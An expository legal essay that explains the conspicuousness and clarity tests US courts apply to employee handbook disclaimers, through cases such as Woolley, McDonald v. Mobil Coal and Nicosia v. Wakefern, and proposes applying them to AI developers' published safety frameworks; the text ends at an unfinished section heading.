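# Conspicuousness and clarity tests for employee handbook disclaimers, applied to AI safety frameworks

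## What a handbook disclaimer is meant to undo

An employee handbook sets out an employer's rules, benefits and disciplinary procedures for staff. Courts in most US states will hold an employer to some of what it writes there, even though nobody negotiated the text or signed it as a contract. To prevent that, employers add a disclaimer, a statement that a document creates no contract or no obligations. Many courts enforce the disclaimer only if a reasonable employee would notice and understand it. Most of these cases concern people who lost their jobs, but they raise a broader question about when the author of a document may make what looks like a promise and take it back in the same document. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to publish documents that raise this question again.

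### The at-will rule

In at-will employment, either side may end the job at any time, with or without a reason. This is the default in every state except Montana, where a 1987 statute requires good cause for dismissal after a probationary period. An employer can also cut the pay or benefits of at-will staff without notice, according to an overview by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), an association of state lawmakers.

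The at-will rule took hold in the late nineteenth century. *The employment-at-will doctrine* (Muhl, 2001) explains that courts of the time saw worker and employer as equals in bargaining, so an employer could dismiss a worker just as freely as the worker could quit. Defenders of the rule still appeal to freedom of contract and to the efficiency of letting either side leave when the arrangement no longer benefits them. *Drafting Chapter 2 of the ALI's Employment Law Restatement* (Hillman, 2015) presents these arguments alongside the critics' reply that employees depend on their wages, cannot easily move, and may reasonably rely on what employers tell them about job security.

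Legislatures have narrowed the at-will rule, for instance by banning dismissals based on race, sex or age. More importantly for handbooks, at-will employment is only a default, so an employer can give it up by promising something else. Hillman quotes the Restatement of Employment Law, a 2015 summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under its version of the rule, either party may end the relationship with or without cause, unless another law, an agreement or a binding promise limits that right. The listed limits include "a binding employer policy statement", and a handbook can be one.

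### How a handbook becomes a contract

An implied contract is a binding agreement that a court infers from conduct or documents, such as a handbook, rather than from a signed contract. Before the 1980s, courts seldom found one in a handbook. *Employee Handbooks and Policy Statements* (Befort, 2017) cites a 1976 Kansas decision for the older view. The court reasoned that any benefit in the employer's policy was a gratuity, because the employer had published the policy on its own initiative and no one had bargained over it.

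The leading case against that view came from Michigan in 1980. Charles Toussaint, a middle manager at the insurer Blue Cross, asked about job security when he was hired and was told he would keep the job as long as he did it. He also received a personnel manual of about 260 pages, under which the company would dismiss staff only for "just cause". The Michigan Supreme Court held that such a provision could bind the employer if it gave employees a legitimate expectation of job security. Three years later, the Minnesota Supreme Court showed how definite a term has to be in *Pine River State Bank v. Mettille*. One section of the bank's handbook described jobs in banking as secure, and another set out reprimands and chances to improve before dismissal. Muhl reports that the court found the first section too weak to create contract rights but the second sufficient.

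New Jersey followed in 1985 with *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche, Inc.*, the state supreme court decision on which its law of disclaimers rests. Richard Woolley joined the company as an engineer in 1969 and received its Personnel Policy Manual within weeks. The company promoted him twice. In 1978, a month after he submitted a report on piping problems in one of the company's buildings, his supervisors told him that a general manager had lost confidence in him. He refused to resign, and the company fired him. Five of the eight manual pages before the court dealt with termination. They described the help a manager should consider giving a struggling employee before dismissal, and they defined five categories of termination (layoff, discharge for performance, disciplinary discharge, retirement and resignation), none of which covered dismissal without cause.

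Two lower courts ruled for the company, reasoning that a promise of long-term employment needed unusually clear proof and that the employee had to give something in return beyond ordinary work. The Supreme Court reversed because it thought that rule suited a special deal with one person, not a manual for a whole workforce. It then applied ordinary contract law.

The first step is an offer, and the court decided whether the manual was one by asking how employees would have understood it, regardless of what the company privately intended. Almost none of them had an individual contract, so the manual was the most reliable statement of their terms. The company had clearly prepared it carefully, and its title presented it as official policy. When superiors call something company policy, the court remarked, "they mean business". The company had given copies mainly to supervisors, but the terms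 covered everyone, and the court inferred that the company wanted everyone to know them.

A contract also requires acceptance and consideration, which is something of value given in return for the promise. Employees supplied both by continuing to work when they were free to quit. The court presumed that employees relied on the manual, so Woolley did not have to prove that he had stayed because of it, and the promise protected even employees who had never opened it.

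The company replied that the manual only expressed its "philosophy" and was not binding because the company could rewrite it at any time. The court found the power to rewrite ambiguous at best, since an employer might also revise an important document to keep it current. It accepted that employers may generally change their manuals but left open how far a change could reduce an already binding promise of job security.

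Nine years later the Supreme Court of New Jersey (1994) restated the test in *Witkowski v. Thomas J. Lipton, Inc.*, in which Lipton had fired a mechanic after an inspection found a can of lubricating oil in his locker. The test is what employees may reasonably expect, given how definite and comprehensive the termination policy is and how the employer prepared and distributed the manual. Lipton had given all employees its manual, which contained a series of warning notices and seven examples of conduct that justified immediate dismissal. The court held that this could be enough to overcome the presumption of at-will employment, although the list was not exhaustive. It also rejected Lipton's fear that such rulings would abolish at-will employment, since the presumption stands until an employee shows that a particular manual overcomes it.

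This law varies by state. Muhl counted 38 states that recognised implied employment contracts in October 2000, while NCSL gives 41 and the District of Columbia. Both counts include contracts based on spoken assurances. Befort names Georgia, Florida and Missouri as places where courts still treat a handbook as a non-binding statement of policy. Most courts that enforce handbooks reason from offer and acceptance, as New Jersey does. A handful rely on estoppel, which bars a person from going back on a promise after leading others to rely on it. Michigan's highest court, the most influential of these, has based the obligation on the benefit an employer gets from having such policies.

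### What a disclaimer does to the inference

Under either theory, the employee's case depends on a reasonable expectation, which the disclaimer is meant to prevent. It changes how a reasonable reader would understand the handbook, so that a disciplinary procedure no longer looks like an offer, rather than cancelling a contract that already exists. Under the New Jersey Courts' *Personnel Manual Creating a Contract* (1997), a model jury instruction, an effective disclaimer defeats the claim even if every other factor favours the employee. Befort finds that a substantial majority of US courts let a clearly stated disclaimer bar enforcement, often without a jury. But some courts find an ambiguity whenever a handbook contains both specific promises of job security and a general denial of them, and some courts that use estoppel treat the disclaimer as one piece of evidence among several.

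The standard description of an effective disclaimer comes at the end of *Woolley*. An employer that does not want its manual to bind it need only include "in a very prominent position" an "appropriate statement". The court spelled out what the statement should convey:

- The manual contains no promise of any kind.
- The employer remains free to change wages and all other working conditions without consulting anyone or obtaining anyone's agreement.
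- The employer keeps the absolute power to fire anyone, with or without good cause.

The formula contains two separate tests. The words "very prominent position" supply the prominence test, which courts also call conspicuousness. A disclaimer passes it if a reasonable reader would notice the disclaimer, given its place and print. The words "appropriate statement" supply the clarity test, which a disclaimer passes if an ordinary reader without legal training would understand what it takes away. The court repeats this pairing in the rest of the opinion, where it refers to a "clear and prominent disclaimer" and to a manual that "prominently and unmistakably" denies its binding force.

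A disclaimer can be conspicuous enough and still fail the clarity test. Del Rossi's *Check Your Employment At-Will Disclaimers* describes a New Jersey appeal in which an employee had sued Valley National Bank for failing to enforce the rules against harassment in its code of conduct. The bank's disclaimer was on the first substantive page, in its own paragraph under a bold title, and the appeal court did not dispute the finding that it was prominent enough. But the disclaimer denied that the code was a "contract of employment", which an employee could reasonably take to mean only that the code did not guarantee a job. On that reading, the bank might still owe its staff the conduct the code described. The decision is unpublished and so has little weight as precedent, but it shows that the doctrine can apply to documents other than handbooks and disputes other than firing.

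A judge normally decides whether a disclaimer is prominent enough, as the Supreme Court of New Jersey confirmed in *Nicosia v. Wakefern Food Corp.* (1994), where the disclaimer failed both tests. A jury sometimes decides the effect of the wording, when reasonable people could disagree about how an employee would understand it.

The court in *Woolley* justified its strict requirements for a disclaimer by saying it would be unfair to let an employer distribute a manual that makes the workforce believe in certain promises and then "renege on those promises". It did not accuse Hoffmann-La Roche of bad faith. The company had almost always followed its manual, but argued as a matter of principle that it had no legal duty to do so. The court answered that an employer's sincere belief about its obligations does not determine what its employees were led to expect. Employers benefit when employees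 believe such promises, and the Michigan court had described that benefit as an "orderly, cooperative and loyal work force". If at-will status mattered so much to the company, it should not have circulated a document likely to persuade people that their jobs were secure.

This reasoning explains why a disclaimer's mere presence is not enough. If employees overlook the disclaimer or cannot understand it, they keep believing the promise, and the employer keeps benefiting from that belief while owing nothing. It also explains why the court required employers only to show "basic honesty" about whether they had offered job security, not to offer it. Befort thinks this is too easy on employers, who now attach disclaimers almost universally and have largely returned handbooks to the unenforceable status they had before 1980. If that is right, the conspicuousness and clarity tests provide much of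 the remaining protection for employees who relied on the handbook.

### Why AI safety frameworks invite the same tests

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer publishes how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. According to a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in September 2023 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had done so. In most frameworks, the developer names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, commits to testing for them, and describes the safeguards it will apply if a model comes close to having them. Many also set conditions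 under which the developer would halt deployment or development.

Like an employee handbook, an AI safety framework is a document that a company writes alone, presents as official policy and keeps the power to revise. Much of the text reads as commitments, which the company then qualifies. Some qualifications are hedges, words that weaken a promise without denying it. The wording in METR's excerpts ranges from Meta's "we will stop development" to xAI's procedures that it "may utilize". Other qualifications are reservation clauses, in which the company keeps the right to change or interpret the document, or outright disclaimers.

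Readers of AI safety frameworks have some difficulty telling what a developer has bound itself to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and found commitments so vague that it is hard to determine whether a company has kept them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, calls the frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies now use, but finds that their enforceability varies substantially.

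Legislators have begun to build on AI safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR quotes, requires a large developer to write a framework, comply with it, and "clearly and conspicuously publish" it on its website. The word "conspicuously" is familiar from the handbook cases, where it applies to the disclaimer that takes back the promise rather than to the publication of the document.

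There is an obvious gap in the comparison. Employees give their work in return for what the handbook offers, and most readers of a safety framework give the developer nothing. The tests can still measure how openly a developer has limited its promises, whether or not a court would ever apply them. So there are two things to find out: whether the limiting sentences in safety frameworks would pass the tests for handbook disclaimers, and whether anyone could rely on such a framework in court. The checks on a handbook come first, in this order:

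1. **Placement and typeface.** Would a reasonable reader notice the disclaimer?
2. **Wording.** Would a reader without legal training understand what it takes away?
3. **Signatures and acknowledgments.** Does a signed or clicked statement that the employee has received, read or agreed to the document make up for a weakness in the first two, or does it create a new one?

The same checks then apply to the frameworks, and the question of who could rely on one comes last.

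## Two disclaimers that failed: McDonald v. Mobil Coal and Nicosia v. Wakefern

In practice the checks on a disclaimer overlap, because a judge looks at the whole page, and the print, wording and surrounding text all affect what an employee would have understood. In the early 1990s, the supreme courts of Wyoming and New Jersey each considered a disclaimer on the first page of an employer's handbook, and both disclaimers failed. The Wyoming justices disagreed sharply about why, which limits what we can conclude from their decision.

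### A sentence in a welcome letter

Craig McDonald worked as a technician at Mobil's Caballo Rojo coal mine in Wyoming from August 1987 to June 1988. According to the Wyoming Supreme Court's *McDonald v. Mobil Coal Producing, Inc.* (1990), the first of two decisions in his case, he left after rumours that he had sexually harassed a female colleague. He said he resigned only because three managers made him choose between resigning and being fired. He sued, claiming among other things that Mobil had broken a contract in its employee handbook.

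The handbook gave McDonald a good deal to rely on. Mobil described a four-step "Fair Treatment Procedure" for raising problems with supervisors without fear of reprisal. It also set out five disciplinary steps, from counselling through two written reprimands and a three-day suspension to discharge, but reserved the right to skip them. It listed seven "fundamental obligations" of the company, including giving helpful consideration to an employee who made a mistake. It told staff that they did not need a union to enjoy job security and consistent treatment.

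Mobil knew that a handbook could bind it, because in 1985 the same court had held in *Mobil Coal Producing, Inc. v. Parks* that the provisions of an earlier edition were part of the employment contract. Mobil then revised the handbook, and the most significant change was a new disclaimer.

The disclaimer was the fourth sentence of a nine-sentence letter on the first page, headed "WELCOME" and signed by the mine manager. The first two sentences greeted the employee, and the third described the handbook as a guide to Mobil's policies and procedures. Then came the disclaimer: "It is not a comprehensive policies and procedures manual, nor an employment contract." Two sentences later the manager wrote that Mobil intended "to continue policies, benefits and rules contained in this handbook", though it might make changes or improvements from time to time. He also invited questions and urged employees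 to read the handbook carefully and keep it in a safe place.

The job application that McDonald signed in July 1987, before he started work, contained a second disclaimer. Under the words "READ CAREFULLY BEFORE SIGNING", he agreed that a job offer and its acceptance did not amount to "a binding contract of any length" and that either side could end the employment at will.

The trial judge granted Mobil summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the parties have no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. The judge thought the handbook's "tenor" could make it look like a contract but that the disclaimer defeated the claim.

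### Five justices and four opinions

The Wyoming Supreme Court reversed that ruling in April 1990, but no majority agreed on the reason. Justice Macy, writing for two of the five justices, accepted that the disclaimer had prevented a contract, because it showed that Mobil did not intend to form one. But he thought Mobil's statements might still bind it through promissory estoppel. McDonald would have to show that Mobil should have expected him to treat its statements as commitments, that he had reasonably relied on them to his detriment, and that only enforcing them could avoid injustice.

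Justice Golden agreed that the case should go back to the trial court, but he rejected estoppel and focused on the disclaimer. The trial judge had found it conspicuous because it was on the first page. Golden replied that location alone did not settle whether it was conspicuous. The disclaimer was a single unlabeled sentence that looked like every other sentence on the page. He contrasted it with an Idaho case in which the disclaimer apparently had the cover page to itself. The personnel manager in that case had read it to the employee, who also heard an explanation of what it meant and was asked to sign below it. Golden wanted Wyoming to require something similar.

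Chief Justice Cardine and Justice Thomas dissented. Cardine thought Mobil "did all it could" to avoid a contract and that the court should have respected that choice. Thomas added that Mobil had followed the guidance in the court's earlier handbook cases, and he feared that employers would see the new ruling as a "cruel and peculiar game of cat and mouse". He counted four justices who thought there was no employment contract, three who rejected estoppel, and three who wanted a trial anyway.

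### The rehearing

At Mobil's request, the court reheard the case to clarify its decision. Justice Golden wrote the lead opinion on rehearing, *McDonald v. Mobil Coal Producing, Inc.* (1991). He adopted a rule from *Jimenez v. Colorado Interstate Gas*, a federal trial court decision. Under that rule, a disclaimer must be conspicuous to be effective against employees, and a judge decides whether it is. Mobil's disclaimer failed this test because it sat in a general welcoming section, with no border, larger print or capitals to set it apart.

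Golden also found the wording unclear about the disclaimer's effect on the employment relationship. He wrote that clarity was essential for "persons untutored in contract law", and he quoted the *Woolley* description of an effective disclaimer as the model. Mobil had not explained that it did not consider itself bound by the handbook. An employee had to infer that from a letter that suggested the opposite by stating an intention to continue the rules and urging employees to keep the handbook safe.

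The advice to read the handbook carefully is weaker evidence than Golden suggested, because an employee who followed it would have reached the disclaimer within four sentences. The intention to continue the rules is harder for Mobil to explain away. Mobil told employees that the handbook was not "an employment contract" and then that it planned to keep to the handbook, but the letter didn't specify which statement would prevail if Mobil skipped a step.

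The opinion is least satisfactory in its treatment of the application form. Golden held that the form's disclaimer was also insufficiently conspicuous, but he gave no reason specific to it. His points about borders and capitals concern the welcome letter and fit the form badly, since McDonald had signed the form under a warning in capitals. Pedersen, who compares similar disclaimer cases with opposite results in *A Subjective Approach to Contracts*, remarks that the court "merely noted" the application disclaimer.

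McDonald's own argument suggests a better explanation, although Golden did not offer it. McDonald argued that his job began at will and that Mobil then changed its terms, first through the handbook and later through its dealings with him. The statement he signed before his first day is good evidence of how the job began, but it does not settle whether Mobil changed the terms later. Thomas replied in his second dissent that Mobil had already issued the handbook when McDonald signed the form, so giving him a copy afterwards could hardly have amended what he had just agreed to.

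### A trial, not a victory

Because the failure of the disclaimers did not prove that Mobil had promised anything, Golden still had to ask whether the handbook could have created a contract. In doing so, he corrected the 1990 reasoning, in which Macy had relied on Mobil's lack of intention to form a contract. Under the objective theory of contract, a company's private intention is irrelevant if its outward words and conduct give the other side reasonable grounds to rely on them. A disclaimer is part of that evidence, along with the rest of the handbook and how the company treats the employee.

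Golden found several signs of a promise in the handbook. Mobil had presented individual treatment and open communication as a substitute for a union, acknowledged "fundamental" obligations and laid down a disciplinary schedule. It had also stated an intention to continue the rules, so McDonald could infer that Mobil would follow them until it changed them, which it had not done. Mobil's conduct was another sign. When McDonald went to his supervisor about the rumours, the supervisor told him to do his job and not worry about them. McDonald said that Mobil's conduct had led him to expect it to follow the handbook's procedures for his colleague's complaint.

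A reasonable person might or might not have taken all this as a binding promise, so Golden called the handbook ambiguous. The court sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the handbook and Mobil's conduct had changed McDonald's at-will employment into a job that Mobil could end only for cause. McDonald still had to prove that a contract existed and that Mobil had broken it. The 1990 opinion had also required him to prove that Mobil forced him to resign.

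Thomas and Cardine still dissented. Thomas, "at a loss to understand what more" Mobil could have done, said the decision "strikes the death knell" for at-will employment in Wyoming. He feared that any conversation after hiring about working conditions could now send a dispute to a jury. Cardine complained that the court had merely given Mobil a list of further requirements. He asked whether a company that met them could count on the court to enforce its disclaimer, or should abolish its handbook. He also objected on doctrinal grounds that a promise on which someone reasonably relies is not yet a contract, and he thought Golden had treated the two as the same.

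Thomas's prediction proved wrong. Over the next six years, the court ruled for employers in at least three disclaimer cases, which Justice Golden (1999) reviewed in *Bouwens v. Centrilift*. In two, both from 1994, the court upheld disclaimers that plainly told employees the employer could dismiss them with or without cause. In the third, from 1997, the employee conceded that the disclaimers were effective. These results also partly answer Cardine's question.

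### How much the Wyoming decision settled

A court's holding is the ruling on which its decision rests, and lower courts must follow it. A judge's passing remarks can persuade later courts but do not bind them. In the 1991 opinion, the words "We hold" introduce the finding that the disclaimers were not conspicuous enough. The criticism of the wording comes earlier, after the word "Additionally", and the sentence that states the holding does not mention it. On its face, then, *McDonald* is a decision about prominence, with a supporting comment about clarity.

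But even the holding lacked a majority. Only Golden and one other justice supported it, evidently Justice Urbigkit, who wrote nothing in either round and must have switched from Macy's position. Macy provided the third vote to send the case back but still wanted to decide it through estoppel. In his view, Mobil's conduct clearly showed that it meant to make binding promises, and the only remaining question was whether enforcing its termination procedures was necessary to avoid injustice. In *Bouwens*, Golden counted the votes and concluded that the two *McDonald* decisions "enjoy no precedential value".

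The opinion's ideas lasted better than its authority. Wyoming courts kept requiring conspicuous disclaimers in other cases, and a guide to the state's employment law by ALFA International (2024) still quotes *McDonald* for the objective theory of contract. For anyone drafting a disclaimer, the case is best read as two judges' careful explanation of why a particular page might mislead an employee.

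### Eleven pages out of 160

Anthony Nicosia joined Wakefern Food Corporation in 1971 and was promoted several times, eventually to warehouse shift supervisor. The company fired him after eighteen and a half years, following at least two thefts from its warehouse. Wakefern said he had failed to keep the goods safe and had not followed the proper procedure when he discovered the thefts. It never accused him of stealing the goods, according to the Supreme Court of New Jersey. Nicosia replied that he had promptly reported the first theft to the inventory control department, and had reported the second to that department and to his own supervisor.

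Wakefern had a 160-page loose-leaf personnel manual, which Nicosia testified he had never seen. He had received only an eleven-page section on discipline. Under that section, the company had to give an employee three written warnings, the last a "final warning", before discharging them for cause. Examples of cause included poor performance, breaking rules and gross negligence. The company could discharge employees immediately for any of eleven separately listed offences, such as theft and falsifying records. Nicosia argued that the company had skipped the required warnings, while Wakefern argued that he had committed an offence that required no warning.

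The eleven pages contained no disclaimer. The full manual had one in the first paragraph of its first page, under the heading "A. Introduction". After a sentence introducing the manual as a statement of company policies, Wakefern said the manual's terms were "not contractual" and were "subject to change and interpretation" as the company alone saw fit, "without prior notice or consideration to any employee".

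The trial judge ruled that this disclaimer was ineffective and let the jury decide whether the eleven-page section or the whole manual had created a contract. The jury found that the eleven-page section had, and that Wakefern had breached it. An appeal court upheld the judgment, and Wakefern went to the state supreme court.

### Why the unseen pages counted

Wakefern argued that a court could not base a contract on an excerpt from a manual, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey agreed on this point. Under *Woolley*, a widely distributed manual can protect even employees who never opened it. The court reasoned that pages employees have not read can therefore also limit their rights, and that an employee "may not select among the provisions".

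The court therefore looked at what Wakefern had issued to its workforce rather than which pages Nicosia had received. Wakefern had given the manual to 300 of its approximately 3,000 workers. About half the workforce was unionised and covered by a separate agreement, so the manual applied to only about 1,500 people. The court found this distribution wide enough and the termination policy definite and comprehensive.

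So the trial judge was wrong to let the jury treat the excerpt as a contract on its own. The court called the error harmless because, setting aside the disclaimer, the entire manual also amounted to a contract, and it included the eleven pages on which Nicosia relied. But he now had to overcome a disclaimer on a page he said he had never seen, and he would have lost if it had been prominent and clear.

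An employee in Wyoming did lose on this point a few years later, in *Bear v. Volunteers of America, Wyoming, Inc*. According to Macy's partial dissent, Jodie Bear did not remember receiving the first page of her employer's personnel policies, which carried the disclaimer, but the majority held her to it and cited *Nicosia* in support. Macy objected that the New Jersey court had repeatedly stressed the distribution of the entire manual. He thought that, with such a small workforce, evidence that one employee had not received the disclaimer was enough to leave the question of distribution for a trial.

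The objection has merit because *Nicosia* bases the rule on what a workforce as a whole can know about its terms of employment, and that reasoning is weaker if the disclaimer page did not circulate with the rest.

### Lawyers' words

The New Jersey court first examined the wording of Wakefern's disclaimer, then its placement. An earlier appeal decision, *Preston v. Claridge Hotel & Casino*, required a disclaimer to tell employees in "straightforward terms" that the employer could discharge them at will. The court said Wakefern's text instead contained "confusing legalese", such as "not contractual", "subject to ... interpretation" and "consideration".

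Outside contract law, "consideration" usually means thoughtfulness, so an employee could easily read Wakefern's sentence as saying that the company need not think about its staff before changing a policy. The phrase "not contractual" is less obscure, but it helps only a reader who knows what an employer may do when there is no contract. The trial judge had made the same point when he described the text as "language that a lawyer would understand" but that employees would not connect with the aims of *Woolley*.

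The court's most useful point concerns the reservation clause, "subject to change and interpretation". Wakefern claimed in effect that this clause left it free to fire Nicosia without the three warnings. But it had not changed the three-step procedure, and it did not dispute that the procedure was in force when it fired him. The court thought an employee could not be expected to understand the clause as a power to dismiss anyone "without actually changing those provisions". A right to change a rule does not obviously include a right to ignore it while it is in force, and McDonald's inference about Mobil's stated intention to continue its policies had rested on the same distinction.

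The disclaimer also never mentioned dismissal. Employees had to infer from a general remark about contracts that the detailed discipline procedure did not protect them. The court quoted *McDonald* and held that employees do not bear the burden of drawing such inferences.

### A first paragraph that did not stand out

Wakefern's disclaimer failed the prominence test as well. The supreme court agreed with the appeal court that the text was "not highlighted, underscored, capitalized" or presented in any other way likely to catch an employee's attention. It stressed that an employer can meet the requirement in many ways and need not use any particular typographical device.

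The court again cited *McDonald* for support, but it misattributed a quotation. The words it quoted about the Wyoming disclaimer, including that it was "not set off in any way", are Golden's description of the disclaimer in *Jimenez*. The mistake matters little, because Golden had called the circumstances of the two disclaimers nearly identical.

All seven justices voted to uphold the judgment, so the jury's verdict stood. This is the main practical difference from *McDonald*. Nicosia had already proved to a jury that Wakefern made a binding promise and broke it, and once the disclaimer failed, the company had no defence left on that point.

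Wakefern also argued that evidence it discovered after the dismissal justified the dismissal in retrospect. The court discussed this at length but declined to decide whether such a defence exists in handbook cases, since the jury had already rejected the accusation about the products. Those pages are plainly remarks in passing. The status of the other parts of the opinion is less obvious:

- **Placement.** This is the firmest holding. In its summary the court relied on the "uncontroverted lack of prominence", which was enough to defeat the disclaimer whatever its wording.
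- **Wording.** The court stated without qualification that the language failed, which makes this at least a second ground for the decision. The New Jersey Courts treat it as law, since their model instruction tells jurors that a disclaimer must convey its message "without confusing legal language".
- **The whole-manual rule.** The court could have reached the same result without it, because the disclaimer failed either way, and the appeal court had left the question open for that reason. But the supreme court used the rule to correct a legal error at trial, and the majority in *Bear* relied on it.

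### What the first page was worth

Both disclaimers appeared early, but that was not enough in either case. Mobil's was in the fourth sentence of the handbook's opening letter, and Wakefern's came right after a one-sentence introduction. Opening pages usually hold greetings and general statements of purpose, so a reader has little reason to look there for a sentence that changes the legal effect of everything after it. Readers will take such a sentence for another formality unless the print makes it stand out.

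The two pages misled employees in different ways. Mobil surrounded its disclaimer with friendly assurances, one of which nearly contradicted it. Wakefern's paragraph contained no such assurance, but it was set in plain type and used technical language. Mobil's wording was easier to understand but told employees too little. Neither company said that it claimed the right to skip its own procedures, the fact that mattered most to someone facing dismissal.

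The two states' courts later disagreed about wording. In *Bouwens*, Betty Bouwens, a field secretary, was laid off although her employer's handbook said it would "give particular attention" to length of service. A disclaimer in capitals at the end of the handbook's introductory page denied that anything in the handbook was intended as "AN EMPLOYMENT CONTRACT". Bouwens conceded that the disclaimer was conspicuous but argued, citing *Nicosia* among other cases, that it was unclear. Golden, now writing for the court, held that a reasonable employee could draw only one conclusion from it. He listed *Nicosia* among contrary decisions and acknowledged that his approach might depart from earlier Wyoming cases.

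The disclaimer in *Bouwens* was no more informative than the one Golden had criticised in 1991. It did not mention dismissal or explain what the absence of a contract would mean, and the same page asked employees to read the booklet carefully and keep it. The capitals were new, and the page did not repeat Mobil's stated intention to continue its policies. Such wording remains risky in New Jersey. In *Maselli v. Valley National Bancorp* (2018), the Appellate Division sent a dispute over the bank's code of conduct back for further proceedings because of the phrase "contract of employment".

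Riker Danzig's *Employee Handbooks May Be Implied Contracts*, a law firm commentary dated 2016 but evidently written soon after *Nicosia*, predicted that New Jersey's strictness would spread, calling the decision the likely "trend of the future". It also described an Idaho ruling, issued two months before *Nicosia*, that gave effect to a disclaimer without requiring special prominence or plain language. Both *Bouwens* and Befort's finding that most courts enforce clearly stated disclaimers suggest that the prediction was too confident.

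Pedersen explains such splits by the questions courts ask. Courts that enforce disclaimers tend to ask what the employer meant to convey, while courts that reject them ask what employees were likely to expect. The justices in *McDonald* divided the same way. Cardine saw the disclaimer as proof that Mobil never meant to make a contract, while Golden asked what McDonald would have understood from the page. Eight years later, in *Bouwens*, Golden asked whether the employer had made clear "an intention not to be legally bound", and a bare denial of an employment contract was enough.

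## Checking placement and typeface

Judges who apply the prominence test rarely work from a checklist, but they keep returning to the same features of the page. A reader with the document in hand can check them in this order:

1. Find the page. A disclaimer may be on the cover, on a sheet of its own, in an introduction or at the very back.
2. Read the heading above it. "Employment at Will" warns readers what is coming, while "General Instructions" does not.
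3. Compare its type with the surrounding text. The usual devices are bold, italics, capitals, underlining, colour and highlighting.
4. Look at the space around it. A border, a separate paragraph or a mostly empty page can also catch the eye.
5. Turn to the promises that the disclaimer limits, usually the disciplinary steps, and see whether the employer repeats it there.

The typographical devices come from *Nicosia*, by way of *Clarke v. Essex Valley Health Care, Inc.* (2014), an unpublished decision of the New Jersey Appellate Division. Gladys Clarke, an emergency-room nurse, had a handbook with three disclaimers. The first was at the top of page three, right after two welcome letters, under the heading "ABOUT THIS HANDBOOK" in bold capitals. The second was on page ten, in the employee relations section, under the bold heading "Employment at Will". The third was on the last page, above the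 employee's signature line. The court held that these did more than *Woolley* required. As in *Nicosia*, no single device was essential.

### A definition from sales law

Some courts in handbook cases looked for a definition of "conspicuous" in the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law on commercial transactions that applies in states that have enacted it. Under the UCC, a sale of goods normally carries an implied warranty of merchantability, roughly a promise that the goods are fit for ordinary use. A seller who excludes that warranty in writing must do so conspicuously, so that buyers have fair notice. An employer that disclaims its handbook is similarly trying to avoid an obligation that the law might otherwise infer.

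A Kansas decision, *J & W Equipment, Inc. v. Weingartner*, quotes the older version of the definition. A term is conspicuous if it is presented so that a reasonable person whose rights it affects "ought to have noticed it". The definition treats as conspicuous a printed heading in capitals, text in the body of a form if it is in "larger or other contrasting type or color", and any term in a telegram. The judge decides whether a term qualifies.

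The law review article *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* observes that this gives judges both a standard (the reasonable person) and a rule (the examples). Following one of the examples is safe, but a drafter who does something else can still argue that a reasonable person would have noticed the disclaimer.

### Disclaimers that looked like everything around them

The Wyoming rule on placement comes from *Jimenez v. Colorado Interstate Gas Co.* (1988), the federal trial court decision that Justice Golden followed in *McDonald*. Edward Jimenez worked for the gas company from 1973 until it dismissed him in a round of job cuts in May 1987. He relied on its standard operating procedures, which listed causes for immediate dismissal and set out disciplinary steps. The company argued that the procedures were guidelines for supervisors, but it had posted them in the employees' coffee room, and the judge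 rejected that defence.

The company also pointed to a disclaimer. It had written that the procedures "do not constitute terms and/or conditions of an employment contract" and that it could modify them as circumstances warranted. The judge went through the page almost item by item:

- The paragraph came under the heading "GENERAL INSTRUCTIONS" and the subheading "CONTENTS".
- No capitals gave notice of a disclaimer.
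- The type was the same size as the rest of the page.
- No border separated the paragraph from its neighbours.

He had no complaint about the wording. He worried that employers might issue "potentially misleading personnel manuals" while keeping the right to depart from them, a concern he took from the South Carolina case *Small v. Springs Industries*. He cited Wyoming's version of the UCC only to show that a judge can decide whether a disclaimer is conspicuous. Letting a judge decide makes sense because the parties seldom dispute where a paragraph is or how large its type is.

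The judge had already found that the procedures required cause for dismissal. Once the disclaimer failed, he ruled that the procedures gave Jimenez contract rights, although Jimenez had not asked for that ruling. Jimenez still lost his claims about job bidding and the grievance procedure, and kept only the claim that the company should have reclassified him instead of dismissing him.

*Hannah v. United Refrigerated Services, Inc.*, decided by the South Carolina Court of Appeals in 1993, was a clearer test of prominence because the employer's wording was good. United told employees that the handbook was a guideline and not intended as a contract, and that the company could dismiss them "at any time with or without cause". Mobil and Wakefern had told their staff much less. But United printed this in ordinary type on the second page of a welcome section.

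Henry Hannah said United fired him in 1989 for exposing colleagues who were selling warehouse products for their own profit. The trial judge found the disclaimer conspicuous and dismissed his contract claim. The appeals court reversed. It asked whether there was "something about the provision that reasonably calls attention to it", and United had in effect conceded that only the disclaimer's location could do that.

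The court compared the page with those in earlier South Carolina cases. In *Johnson v. First Carolina Financial Corp.*, the employer put a disclaimer at the start of the handbook, another after the disciplinary procedures and a third, in capitals, at the end. In *Marr v. City of Columbia*, the city printed its disclaimer in large letters on the front cover and again in large bold type on a separate page. Both employers won. In *Kumpf v. United Telephone*, the company printed its disclaimer in ordinary type in a section headed "conclusion" and lost. The *Kumpf* court used the UCC definition of "conspicuous" because *Small* required a disclaimer to be conspicuous without defining the word.

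United had a better precedent in *Nettles v. Techplan Corp.*, a 1988 federal decision that upheld a disclaimer in ordinary type because it had its own paragraph on the first page of the manual. The *Hannah* court agreed that location is a factor but did not think this location would attract attention. It did not explain why an ordinary paragraph might attract attention on page one but not on page two.

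An employer can also win by proving that the employee actually knew about the disclaimer, because an employee who knew about it didn't need notice. The trial judge had ruled against Hannah on this ground too. The appeals court disagreed because Hannah testified that he had read parts of the handbook but could not say which parts.

### Disclaimers that passed without bold type

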